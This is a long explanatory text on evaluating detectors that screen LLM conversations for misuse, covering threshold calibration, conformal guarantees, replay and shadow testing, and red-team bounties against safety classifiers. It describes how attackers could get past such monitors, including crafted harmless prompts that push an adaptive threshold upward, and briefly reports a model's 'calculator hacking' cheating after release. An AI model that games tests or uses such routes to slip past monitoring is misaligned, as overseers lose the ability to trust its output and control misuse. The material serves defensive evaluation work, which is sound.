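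The expected FPR is 0.15%, or 15,000 false alerts a day instead of the 10,000 implied by the published figure. With 200 false alarms among 200,000 turns, the same calculation gives 0.1005%, so a large sample almost removes this bias. A larger sample can't correct for differences between March's and April's traffic.

### Checkpoints chosen on the test

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from provenance-based intrusion detection. These systems record a computer's activity as a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections and whose links are the interactions between them. The detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags nodes that behave unusually.

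In *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt eight leading systems in a common framework and found nine shortcomings that hindered practical use. A simple neural network matched or beat the best of these systems on five of seven datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

*Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bilot and Pasquier, 2025), a summary for practitioners, reports that some systems learned their text features partly from test data and that many relied on arbitrary thresholds set by hand. Researchers also tended to tune their own system extensively but not the systems they compared it with, which makes even a comparison of rankings unfair.

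A later audit found test-data selection in the group's own code. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, read the released code of nine detectors. Four used test labels to select what they reported:

- Orthrus and Velox, both from Bilot's group, kept the checkpoint with the best test results. Velox is the simple neural network.
- ThreaTrace used recall and precision on the test to decide whether to accept a set of models.
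- MAGIC took its threshold from the test's precision-recall curve, although its paper describes a threshold based on harmless data.

Four of the other five did not use test labels in this way. The fifth, Kairos, used fixed daily cut-offs but didn't explain where they came from. As MAGIC shows, a reader can't always detect this leak from the paper alone.

Moon and colleagues then measured how much the choice of checkpoint matters. They trained 40 copies of Orthrus and 40 of a corrected Velox on each of two DARPA recordings, CADETS and THEIA, and saved seven checkpoints of each copy. They scored each checkpoint by attack detection precision (ADP), which is 1 if the detector can find at least part of every attack without any false alarms. The table shows the average ADP under three ways of choosing the checkpoint.

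| Recording and detector | Best for this copy on the test | Best for the other 39 copies on the test | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS, Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| CADETS, Velox | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| THEIA, Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| THEIA, Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

Choosing each copy's checkpoint by its test score nearly doubled the average score. If some amount of training had been better for all the copies, using the checkpoint that worked best for the other 39 would have produced most of the gain. It produced little or none, so most of the gain came from picking the checkpoint where each copy happened to score well by chance.

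The better detector on each recording stayed the same under all three rules, which supports using such scores to compare detectors. The loss was also smaller elsewhere. When Moon and colleagues switched to the last checkpoint, ADP fell in 26 of 30 combinations of detector and recording, but the median fall was only 0.03. Many of those detectors already scored close to zero, so their scores could not fall much.

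A rule that ignores the test labels can still be bad. In a separate comparison, Moon and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest error on harmless validation data. This rule picked the first checkpoint for six of ten copies of a simple detector, and the simple detector looked much worse than a more complex one. When they used the last checkpoint instead, the two detectors were about equal. A developer therefore has to compare such rules on earlier data and choose one before the test.

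### When the queue is full

Ranking all the alerts from a finished recording can also hide a shortage of reviewers. One copy of Orthrus had an ADP of 0.50, but a reviewer working down its ranking would have had to open 6,754 alerts to reach the last attack.

Moon and colleagues also replayed some recordings in two-hour blocks, with a limit on how many alerts could be outstanding. In one recording, earlier alerts had filled all ten places when two alerts about a real attack arrived, so the system discarded both. With a higher limit, it kept them. In another recording, the system kept alerts for both attacks with a limit of ten, but for neither with a limit of five. These individual cases don't show how often this happens, but a top-*k* score over the whole recording would not have revealed the problem.

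Tests on streaming data seem to be rare in some fields. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies, mostly reviews, of datasets for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, and none reported such a test. Reviews leave out many details, so some of the underlying experiments may have included one.

### Thresholds from harmless traffic

An operator usually has plenty of harmless traffic and few confirmed attacks, so one practical method is to set the threshold using harmless data alone. In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested four learned detectors this way. They set each threshold at the highest score of any harmless validation item. They chose checkpoints using separate attacks from before the test period and did not use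 the test data until the end.

They also switched off Orthrus's clustering step, which normally divides the nodes flagged by the threshold into two clusters by score and reports the higher-scoring one. The division depends on scores from the whole test period, and it assumes that the flagged nodes include an attack. In a month without an attack, the higher-scoring cluster would contain only false alarms.

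Guerra and colleagues used an allowlist as a baseline. It flags any process whose program name or file path did not appear in the training data. The table compares the allowlist with the best learned detector on each of four DARPA recordings. The detector with the highest AUC is often not the one with the highest F1.

| Recording | Highest AUC, learned | Highest F1, learned | F1, allowlist | FPR, allowlist |
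|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.842 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.12% |
| FiveDirections | 0.943 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.14% |
| Trace | 0.997 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.03% |
| Theia | 0.994 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.24% |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four recordings. It also had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient, which also penalises both misses and false alarms. On Trace, one detector had an AUC of 0.997 but caught almost no attacks at its threshold. Attacks were so rare that a few harmless processes with higher scores were enough to spoil the result.

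This doesn't show that a list of names is a good defence. Its F1 is very low on two of the recordings, and an attacker can evade it by using programs already on the computer. It also raised more false alarms than most of the learned detectors, whose thresholds were very strict. On Theia, Guerra and colleagues cut the threshold of the best learned detector, their own Theseus, to 0.6 times its original value. Its F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, overtaking the allowlist's, with an FPR of only 0.03%.

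The 0.623 comes from the test curve, which Guerra and colleagues present as a sensitivity check. It shows that Theseus ranks processes well on Theia. An operator with only the validation data could not have known that 0.6 was a good multiplier. Lowering the threshold helped much less on Cadets and FiveDirections.

An evaluation of a misuse detector could include a similarly simple baseline, such as a list of phrases from earlier attacks, fixed before the test period. If a complex detector can't beat this baseline at a threshold chosen in advance, there is not yet evidence that its complexity helps.

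### The highest harmless score

Using the highest harmless score as the threshold means that the sample size determines the FPR. If a new harmless item comes from the same traffic as *N* validation items, it is equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it comes first, and so triggers a false alarm, is

1 / (*N* + 1)

With 999 validation items, the expected false positive rate is 0.1%. With 999,999, it is one in a million, or about ten false alerts a day if there are ten million turns a day. Adding validation data can only raise the threshold, so recall falls or stays the same. Moon and colleagues showed the effect by giving one detector smaller and smaller parts of its validation day. The median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464, with no change to the detector or the test.

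An operator can choose the FPR directly by setting the threshold at a lower-ranked score. With 999,999 harmless turns, a threshold at the 1,000th-highest score gives an expected FPR of 0.1%. This threshold is also much less sensitive to a single odd turn. Both calculations assume that future harmless traffic resembles the validation sample.

### Should later culprits stay in the training data?

Guerra and colleagues kept processes in the training data even if the labels later identified them as malicious. The labels show that a process took part in an attack, but often not when its malicious behaviour began. The same process may have done ordinary work for days beforehand, and a real detector would have learned from that work.

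Removing it from the training data would use knowledge from the test period. It would also make the test easier, because the detector would give the process a higher score just for being unfamiliar. Moon and colleagues found that MAGIC's released code similarly removes training interactions that involve nodes labelled as malicious. MAGIC's training data also includes events from after the test period.

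The equivalent for a misuse detector is an account that the operator bans in June. If the account's March conversations were harmless, or nobody yet knew otherwise, they belong in the training data of a detector built in April. An evaluator who deletes them makes the account's writing style newer to the detector in June than it would have been.

### How Conf-Guard sets a threshold from attacks

A threshold set on harmless traffic controls false alarms but not recall. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) instead sets the threshold on known attacks, so that the detector stops at least a chosen share of them, γ, before the user sees a harmful reply. The method comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns a model's scores into guarantees without assuming how the scores are distributed.

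Conf-Guard starts with a score *s* for the conversation up to turn *t*. A low score is suspicious, which is the opposite of the convention used so far. The score can come from an existing jailbreak classifier, from how far the latest turn is from its five nearest neighbours in a collection of harmless turns, or from both.

The system generates each reply and scores it before showing it to the user. If the score is at or below the threshold λ, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation. The last turn that the user sees is therefore

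τ(λ) = (first turn with *s* ≤ λ) − 1

If no score falls that low, the conversation runs to its end.

To choose λ, the operator needs *n* attack conversations with a label τ\* for each, marking the last turn before the first harmful reply. The detector stops an attack in time if τ(λ) ≤ τ\*. The calibrated threshold is the lowest λ that satisfies

(number of attacks stopped in time) / *n* ≥ γ(*n* + 1) / *n*

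Multiplying by *n* gives a simpler version: the detector has to stop at least γ(*n* + 1) of the calibration attacks in time. For a new attack, the guarantee is then

P(τ ≤ τ\*) ≥ γ

The proof uses the same ranking argument as before. Each attack has a lowest threshold that would stop it in time. If the new attack's threshold is equally likely to hold any rank among those of the *n* + 1 attacks, the chance that it exceeds the calibrated threshold is at most 1 − γ.

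### Why 19 attacks is the minimum

The detector can't stop more than *n* of the *n* calibration attacks, so a usable threshold requires γ(*n* + 1) ≤ *n*, or

*n* ≥ γ / (1 − γ)

For γ = 95%, this is 0.95/0.05 = 19.

| Calibration attacks | Number to stop in time | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18.05, which is impossible | None; the system halts every conversation |
| 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 60 | 58 | 2 |
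| 416 | 397 | 19 |

With 18 attacks, no threshold meets the condition, so the formula sets λ to infinity. The system then halts every conversation before the first reply, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the service useless. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 attacks.

A threshold set from only 19 attacks meets the 95% guarantee but can still be unreliable, because the 95% is an average over all the sets of calibration attacks the operator might have collected. With 19 attacks, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold that stops fewer than 85% of future attacks. With 416 attacks, the threshold would usually stop between about 93% and 97%.

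### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee requires conversations to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration attacks and the new one is equally probable. As an example of exchangeable conversations, Zhang and colleagues describe a developer who repeatedly picks an attacker at random from a fixed pool and lets that person try to break the model. Turns within a conversation can still depend on each other. The guarantee also requires the developer to choose the scoring method without using the calibration attacks.

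Real attackers don't come from a fixed pool, and June's attacks may be systematically harder to stop than those a red team wrote in March. The guarantee also applies to each conversation, not to each attacker. If 5% of attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on conversations in which one language model attacked another using 13 strategies, and on attacks human red-teamers wrote. They found no violations of the guarantee in 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier, or when they calibrated on only 15 to 60 attacks. These tests confirm that the method works when its assumption holds, which the proof already implies.

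In the more informative test, the researchers broke the assumption by calibrating on some attack strategies and testing on others. The guarantee held in most cases but not all, so an operator facing a new strategy should treat 95% as a target the detector may miss.

The guarantee puts no limit on false refusals. To compare detectors, Zhang and colleagues set each one to refuse 5% of harmless conversations and measured how many attacks produced a harmful reply that the user saw. The table shows the results with the protected model's normal safety behaviour.

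| Test conversations | Conf-Guard | Best existing classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on GPT-5 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Human-written attacks | 19.8% | 31.4% |

Conf-Guard did better on two of the three datasets, with the largest gain on the human-written attacks. But almost 20% of those attacks still succeeded. The operator would have to refuse more than 5% of harmless conversations to bring that down to 5%.

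The comparison at 5% measures how well the scores separate attacks from harmless conversations. An operator can't use it to set a live threshold, because they can't know in advance which threshold will result in refusing exactly 5% of future harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues warn against this use and advise fixing γ beforehand according to how much risk the operator will accept.

### Thresholds that change during use

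If attacks or ordinary traffic change, a calibrated threshold gradually becomes wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to existing methods for handling such changes but leave them for future work. One approach is to adjust the threshold while the detector runs.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with high scores suspicious again, and the operator wants an FPR of 0.1%. After each harmless turn, the operator updates the threshold θ:

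θ_new = θ + η(*f* − 0.001)

Here *f* is 1 if the detector flagged the turn and 0 if not, and η sets the step size. With η = 0.01, each false alarm raises the threshold by about 0.01, and each harmless turn that passes lowers it by 0.00001. The two effects balance when the detector flags one harmless turn in 1,000.

Adding up the updates over *T* harmless turns gives

average FPR − 0.001 = (θ_end − θ_start) / (η*T*)

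The threshold can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because above 1 the detector flags nothing and the threshold falls. After a million harmless turns, the average FPR is therefore within about 0.01 percentage points of the target, however the traffic has changed. This result doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies only to the long-run average, so the FPR on a particular day can still be far from 0.1%.

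The method also needs reviewers to determine promptly which flags were false. If misuse is rare, the operator can treat unflagged turns as harmless with little error. If reviews take a week and a harmless new trend raises the FPR to 1%, a service with ten million turns a day would produce 700,000 false alerts before the first correction. Controlling recall this way is even harder, because the operator learns about missed attacks late or never.

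Attackers could also exploit the updates. With η = 0.01, twenty harmless prompts written to trigger false alarms would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, and a real attack scoring below 0.9 could then go unflagged. Smaller steps or a cap on the threshold would reduce this risk, but the detector would adapt more slowly to genuine changes.

An operator can avoid waiting for labels by setting each week's threshold at the 99.9th percentile of the previous week's scores. This uses only past information, so it follows the rule on available information. However, it targets the number of alerts rather than the FPR. After a large wave of attacks, the attacks' high scores would raise the next week's threshold, making the detector less sensitive just when misuse was most common.

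## Can recorded conversations stand in for live use?

Once the data, labels and threshold all have correct dates, an evaluator can replay last month's traffic in its original order through a new detector. Until the detector first blocks something in a conversation, the replay shows what it would have done in live use. After that block, the rest of the recorded conversation would not have taken place.

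### One conversation, two branches

Suppose a user asks three harmless questions and then hints at a harmful goal at turn 4. Nothing stopped the original conversation, so the recording continues to a harmful reply at turn 7. In the replay, a new detector flags turn 4.

| Turn | In the recording | With the new detector live |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The user asks harmless questions | The same |
| 4 | The model answers | The detector blocks the answer |
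| 5–6 | The user builds on the answer | The user gives up, rephrases or opens a new account |
| 7 | The model gives a harmful reply | Unknown |

The replay counts as a success with a three-turn lead, which is correct if the user gives up. But if the user rephrases and gets through, the detector has only delayed the harm.

Suppose a detector blocks 90 of 100 attacks in time when the recorded conversations are replayed. If half of the blocked users try once more and the detector misses a third of their new attempts, another 15 attackers succeed. In-time recall is then 90% per recorded conversation but only 75% per attacker.

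Recordings can also end too early. If an older safeguard blocked the user at turn 4, there is no turn 5 to replay, so an evaluator can't tell what would have followed if a more lenient detector had let the conversation continue.

The main alternatives to fixed replay each fill part of this gap:

| Method | What it can measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed replay | False alarms and timing up to the first block | What users do after a block |
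| Simulated user | Whether a persistent user eventually gets through | How many real users persist |
| Shadow deployment | How often the detector flags current traffic | Recall, and reactions to blocks |
| Seeded test conversations | Recall on known attacks in the live system | Recall on attacks nobody has written yet |
| Randomised rollout | How blocking affects real users | Anything that would require leaving dangerous requests unguarded |

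### What fixed replay is good for

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) used fixed replay to test a detector called JDPI. JDPI converts text into a vector and checks whether the vector is closer to typical harmful or harmless examples. Each of the 896 test conversations pairs a complete prompt with the same content spread over a series of user turns.

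Qiu and Li set the threshold on complete prompts, then replayed conversations, scoring the user's accumulated messages after every turn. JDPI wrongly flagged 11% of benign complete prompts and 22% of benign conversations at least once. An ordinary classifier using the same vectors wrongly flagged 10.7% of the prompts and 100% of the conversations, a failure that a test on complete prompts would have missed. The ranking of the two methods is less certain, because at an earlier training checkpoint the classifier was more accurate than JDPI in the same replay (87.6% against 83.5%).

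JDPI flagged 95.8% of the harmful conversations, but that figure doesn't measure how many attackers it would have stopped in live use. The data contains no model replies, so nobody can tell which attacks would have worked, and the user's turns stay the same whatever the detector does.

Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Their probe cut the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. Shade adapts to defences, but it had produced these attacks against the existing safeguards of a system called Beam. If the probe had been live, Shade could have changed its approach after a block, so 0.56% is probably too low for an attacker who faces the probe.

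### How much depends on the other side?

*TurnFlow* (2026) measures how badly recorded user turns can transfer between models. It tests language models on everyday tasks, such as travel planning, with a simulated user who responds to each model. The researchers took cases in which one model passed and another failed, then gave one model the user turns recorded with the other. This turned 45.8% of the failures into passes and 54.2% of the passes into failures. When a model instead got the user turns from its own earlier run, only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

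Most of this does not show in the average pass rate, which across 200 matched cases was 35.0% with replayed turns and 36.5% with the responsive user. The large effects come from cases chosen because the models disagreed, so they don't mean that half of all replayed verdicts are wrong. The study tested assistants rather than detectors, but the problem may still apply to detectors because a block changes a conversation more abruptly than a differently worded answer does.

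*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses replay to study how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. It limits its conclusions to the user messages already observed and excludes any effect of the user adapting later.

Replay works better over a single step. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and used these replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 but actually occurred 35.2 times per 100,000.

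Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment, including the model's tools, differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Conversation openings recorded with one model were therefore a fairly good substitute for openings with its successor. Unlike a blocked attacker, though, most ordinary ChatGPT users had little reason to change their behaviour to get round the new model.

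An operator can use the same method where an old safeguard cut a conversation short. The model writes the missing reply offline, and only a judge reads it. This recovers one turn, but not how the user would have responded to it.

### Simulating the user

An evaluator needs a simulated user to continue the conversation past that turn. In *TurnFlow*, a language model reads the assistant's reply, fixed rules determine the user's next action, and a language model writes the user's message. When the researchers instead gave a language model the whole scenario and let it choose the next action, it often ended the task too soon or let side issues displace the final test.

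Replacing the language model behind the simulator changed pass rates by no more than 4%. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of model, but the test left the simulator's fixed rules unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated user follows controlled aims and can't change direction as freely as a human would.

A misuse evaluation needs a simulated attacker, like the language model that attacked other models in the tests of Conf-Guard. The evaluator can use it to test whether repeated attempts get past a particular detector, but not to measure how many people keep trying, because the designer decides when the simulation stops. In the example of the 100 attacks, the evaluator would have to assume that half of the blocked users try again.

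Interactive tests also stay useful for longer than fixed ones. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that one fixed set of test conversations exposed almost no failures in Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models within a year of the set's release. Interactive testing still found new failures in later turns, but needed many more queries.

### A month of shadow deployment

Shadow deployment uses current traffic from real users instead of recorded traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran the final Constitutional Classifiers++ system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A small probe screened every exchange and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The combined system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

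These figures measure compute use and the burden on ordinary users, but not recall. If 100 of the million queries were harmful, the 500 refusals could include all 100 or none, so recall could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

Even estimates of the burden on harmless users are approximate. A harmless user who gets a refusal may rephrase and get another, or may leave. In shadow deployment, users never learn of the detector's verdict, so they don't react to it. If an older safeguard is active at the same time, it also affects which traffic the new detector receives.

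Shadow deployment is good at finding false alarms that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for fabricated content in an AI agent's output. On its first day in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The offline test had produced no false alarms, but it included only four harmless cases.

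After the researchers fixed the rule, the monitor ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This would happen if there were no fabrications, but also if the monitor missed them all.

Hospitals call the same procedure a silent trial. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. A silent trial of a misuse detector would have to be very long to include many serious cases, and reviewers would still have to find the cases the detector missed.

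### Red-teaming and seeded tests

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system's robustness by paying red-teamers up to $35,000 to find ways past it. The red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts.

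Unlike recorded users, red-teamers can react to a block. But finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence of an improvement over the older pair of classifiers, which had 13 in 695,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Vulnerabilities per attempt also doesn't measure recall, because it depends on how skilled the red-teamers are and how often they repeat themselves.

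A bounty programme can miss attacks too. One programme produced no jailbreak that worked fully on all eight questions against an intermediate version of the system. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

An operator can also run harmful test conversations written by its staff through the live service. Because the staff know these conversations are harmful, they can calculate recall directly. If the detector stops 190 of 200, recall is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 98%. Repeating the test every week would reveal a sudden failure.

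Unlike shadow deployment, a seeded test also covers the blocking mechanism. This matters because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks. The operator has to mark the seeded conversations to keep them out of training data and misuse statistics, and ensure only authorised staff can receive any harmful replies. The test measures recall only on attacks the staff thought of.

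### When success looks like failure

After a detector goes live, its actions change the outcomes evaluators use to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls, so the correct warning counts as a false alarm.

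Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows the model's apparent performance as treatment improves.

| Cases prevented among flagged patients | Apparent recall | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 53% |
| 40 | 67% | 27% |
| 70 | 33% | 7% |

The model's predictions are the same in every row. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulates this effect. Apparent recall fell by about 40% and apparent precision by about 65% when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The paper corrects for the effect by estimating how many cases the treatment prevented. This correction needs a good model of the treatment's effect and handles only one prediction per patient, so it would not directly work for a detector that scores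 every turn.

Retraining on the changed outcomes can do lasting damage. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They assumed that 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death, then retrained it on the resulting records. After one retraining, its AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without the prevented deaths, and its false positive rate was 73% instead of 56%. Averaged over all rounds, the loss was smaller, with the false positive rate rising from 40% to 52%. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that in the journal version, the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged) after one retraining.

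A misuse detector has the same problem if "harmful" means that the user received a harmful reply, because every successful block then counts as a false alarm. The operator can avoid this more easily than a hospital can, since a reviewer can read the withheld reply, whereas no doctor can observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

Feedback can also make a bad model look good. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, doctors deny a life-support treatment to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, and the resulting deaths seem to confirm the prediction. An operator would make a similar mistake by counting every account banned because of the detector as confirmed misuse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm a group of patients and still be good at separating high-risk from low-risk patients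 after deployment. Steady accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a detector is beneficial.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general account of models that change their own data. Let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that arises when model θ is in use, and let ℓ measure the model's errors. The expected error in live use, which they call performative risk, is

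PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

In a replay, the data comes from the old model's deployment, but the errors are the new model's:

DPR(θ_old, θ_new) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ_new)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_old)

Perdomo and colleagues use the term "decoupled performative risk" for a model's expected loss on data collected while a different model was deployed. An evaluator who reports this as live performance assumes that changing the model would not change the data in any relevant way.

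Suppose there are two kinds of attack, A and B. The old detector catches 95% of A and 30% of B, so attackers mostly use B, and the recorded attacks are 20% A and 80% B. A new detector catches 60% of A and 95% of B. In a replay, its recall is 88%, against 43% for the old one. If attackers respond by switching to 80% A, its live recall is 67%, so the live improvement is 24 percentage points instead of the 45 measured in the replay.

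The operator can retrain on the new traffic, and attackers can adapt again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data responds only weakly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends such guarantees to a broad class of methods that keep learning as data arrives. Once training settles, the detector is the best one for the traffic it produces, but it may still miss much of the misuse in that traffic.

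Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever the operator deploys it. Attackers who learn from experience break this assumption. A detector that works in January may face different attacks in June because people have had time to study it.

### Who can be in the control group?

A randomised trial would measure the effect of blocking directly. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole hospitals or wards to use a model or do without it. Ansari and colleagues discuss withholding a model's output for randomly chosen patients, but warn that this may put those patients at risk once doctors rely on the model.

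The objection is stronger for dangerous misuse. An operator can't allow requests for help with a weapon just to create a control group, because the possible victims are outsiders who never agreed to take part. Both groups have to keep the existing safeguards, and only one gets the new detector. The trial can then measure what the new detector adds, but not what would happen without any protection. It can also measure how often blocks lead harmless users to rephrase, complain or leave.

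Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single conversations, since a blocked user could otherwise try again a minute later in a conversation that the new detector doesn't check. New accounts can still bias the comparison. If 300 blocked users open new accounts and the operator assigns these at random, about 150 will be in the control group. Attacks will then rise in that group and fall in the other, making the new detector look more effective than it is.

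A staged rollout, starting with perhaps 1% of accounts, limits the damage if the detector malfunctions. But attackers may not notice a detector that covers so few accounts, or may move to the other 99%, so its early results can be better than those after full deployment.

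## What would an honest online evaluation require?

An operator can learn a lot about a new detector from recorded traffic before the detector affects any user. For the evaluation to be honest, the evaluator has to replay the traffic in time order and give the detector only the information it would have had in live use. The protocol below is a proposal, not an established standard, and combines practices from data-stream research, fraud detection, malware detection and medicine.

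### The protocol

Before the test period, the evaluator writes down:

- the unit of decision, such as a turn, and the unit for each error rate
- the definition of harm, including the policy version and the rule for finding the onset
- the rule for setting the threshold
- the retraining schedule, including any emergency updates
- the measures to publish

The evaluator then replays the traffic. At each decision time *d*, the steps are:

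1. Release every label that had arrived by *d*.
2. If the schedule calls for a new detector, train it on *A*(*d*), the information available at *d*, and set its threshold by the rule.
3. Score the prefix that existed at *d*.
4. Record the score, threshold, verdict and detector version, and never change them.
5. If the detector blocks, stop replaying that conversation.
6. Put the item in a queue until the date when its label would arrive.

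Once the labels have had time to mature, the evaluator compares them with the recorded verdicts.

Writing down the settings before testing stops the evaluator from choosing whichever ones suit the results. In *KONTOGRAPH*, Abolfadl (2026) did this for a system that looks for money laundering in instant payments, putting the evaluation plan into a version-control system, which records every change, before any model existed. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) plans a similar test for ranking suspicious files, with the threshold set to catch 95% of the malware in earlier validation data and not adjusted on the test data.

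Step 6 is difficult because the recorded label dates depend on the old detector. Suppose the old detector flagged a conversation on 3 March and a reviewer confirmed it on 5 March. If the new detector would have passed that conversation, the reviewer might never have read it, so the evaluator should not add the verdict to the new detector's training data on 5 March. If only the new detector flags a conversation, the evaluator has to assume a review delay, such as the usual one for flagged conversations. The written plan should also state this assumption.

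### From test-then-train to delayed labels

The core of this procedure is test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, from "predictive sequential". Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, credit it to work by Dawid in 1984. The current model predicts each item, the evaluator scores the prediction, and the model then trains on the item. After *i* items, the error rate is

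*P*(*i*) = (1/*i*) × Σ *L*(*y*ₖ, *ŷ*ₖ), summed from *k* = 1 to *i*

Here *y*ₖ is the true label, *ŷ*ₖ is the prediction, and *L* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one.

This average includes every past item, so a weak detector in January still affects the figure for December. Evaluators can instead average over a sliding window of recent items, or use a fading factor to reduce the weight of older results. With a fading factor of 0.9, each new item gets a weight of 0.1 and the weight of every older item shrinks by 10%. The average then effectively covers about ten items, which is much too few for rare misuse.

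Test-then-train normally assumes that each label arrives straight after the prediction. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) drops this assumption. Each item waits in a queue, and the model trains on it only when its label arrives. The evaluator scores the prediction the model made when the item first appeared, and also records a refined prediction that the model makes for the same item after learning from 100 more labels.

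Refined predictions are useful when forecasting whether a flight will be late, for example, because passengers can still benefit from an update. A blocking detector can't take back a reply that the user has read, so only its original prediction should count. Awad and Sengar found that refined predictions recovered performance lost to label delay when the data was changing, but made no difference when it was stable. Crediting a misuse detector with refined predictions would therefore overstate its performance most when attacks were changing.

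Some operators can't wait weeks for a result. Prati and de Faria propose an interim estimate that counts each unlabelled item by its predicted probability. If 1,000 unflagged conversations each have a 0.2% chance of being harmful, they count as two misses until the verdicts arrive. In tests on synthetic and real data, this correction recovered recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1. It depends on accurate probabilities, so a new kind of attack that the detector scores near zero would hardly count.

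### Fifteen conversations, with and without leaks

Suppose an operator receives ten harmless conversations, one a day, and five harmful ones over the same ten days. Each conversation has three turns. The detector checks every reply before the user sees it, so a flag on the first harmful reply is in time.

The detector flags a turn if its score exceeds 0.70. The operator chose this threshold using last month's traffic, where it flagged 10% of harmless conversations. The detector also flags any first message that uses a jailbreak template on its list. The operator adds a template once a reviewer has confirmed an attack that used it, which takes seven days.

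| Day of attack | Template | Scores at turns 1, 2, 3 | First harmful reply | Honest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Turn 2 | Missed |
| 3 | None | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | Turn 2 | Flagged in time |
| 4 | P | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 | Turn 2 | Missed |
| 6 | None | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | Turn 2 | Flagged too late |
| 9 | P | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Turn 2 | Flagged in time |

The verdict on the first attack arrives on day 8, so template P is on the list by day 9 but not by day 4. Three harmless conversations score 0.72, 0.75 and 0.81 at their last turn, and no other harmless turn scores above 0.60. Recall in time is 40% (2/5). The false positive rate is 30% per conversation (3/10) and 10% per turn (3/30).

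The evaluator now repeats the test with three leaks, first one at a time and then together:

| Version of the test | Recall | FPR per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 30% |
| Labels arrive immediately | 60% | 30% |
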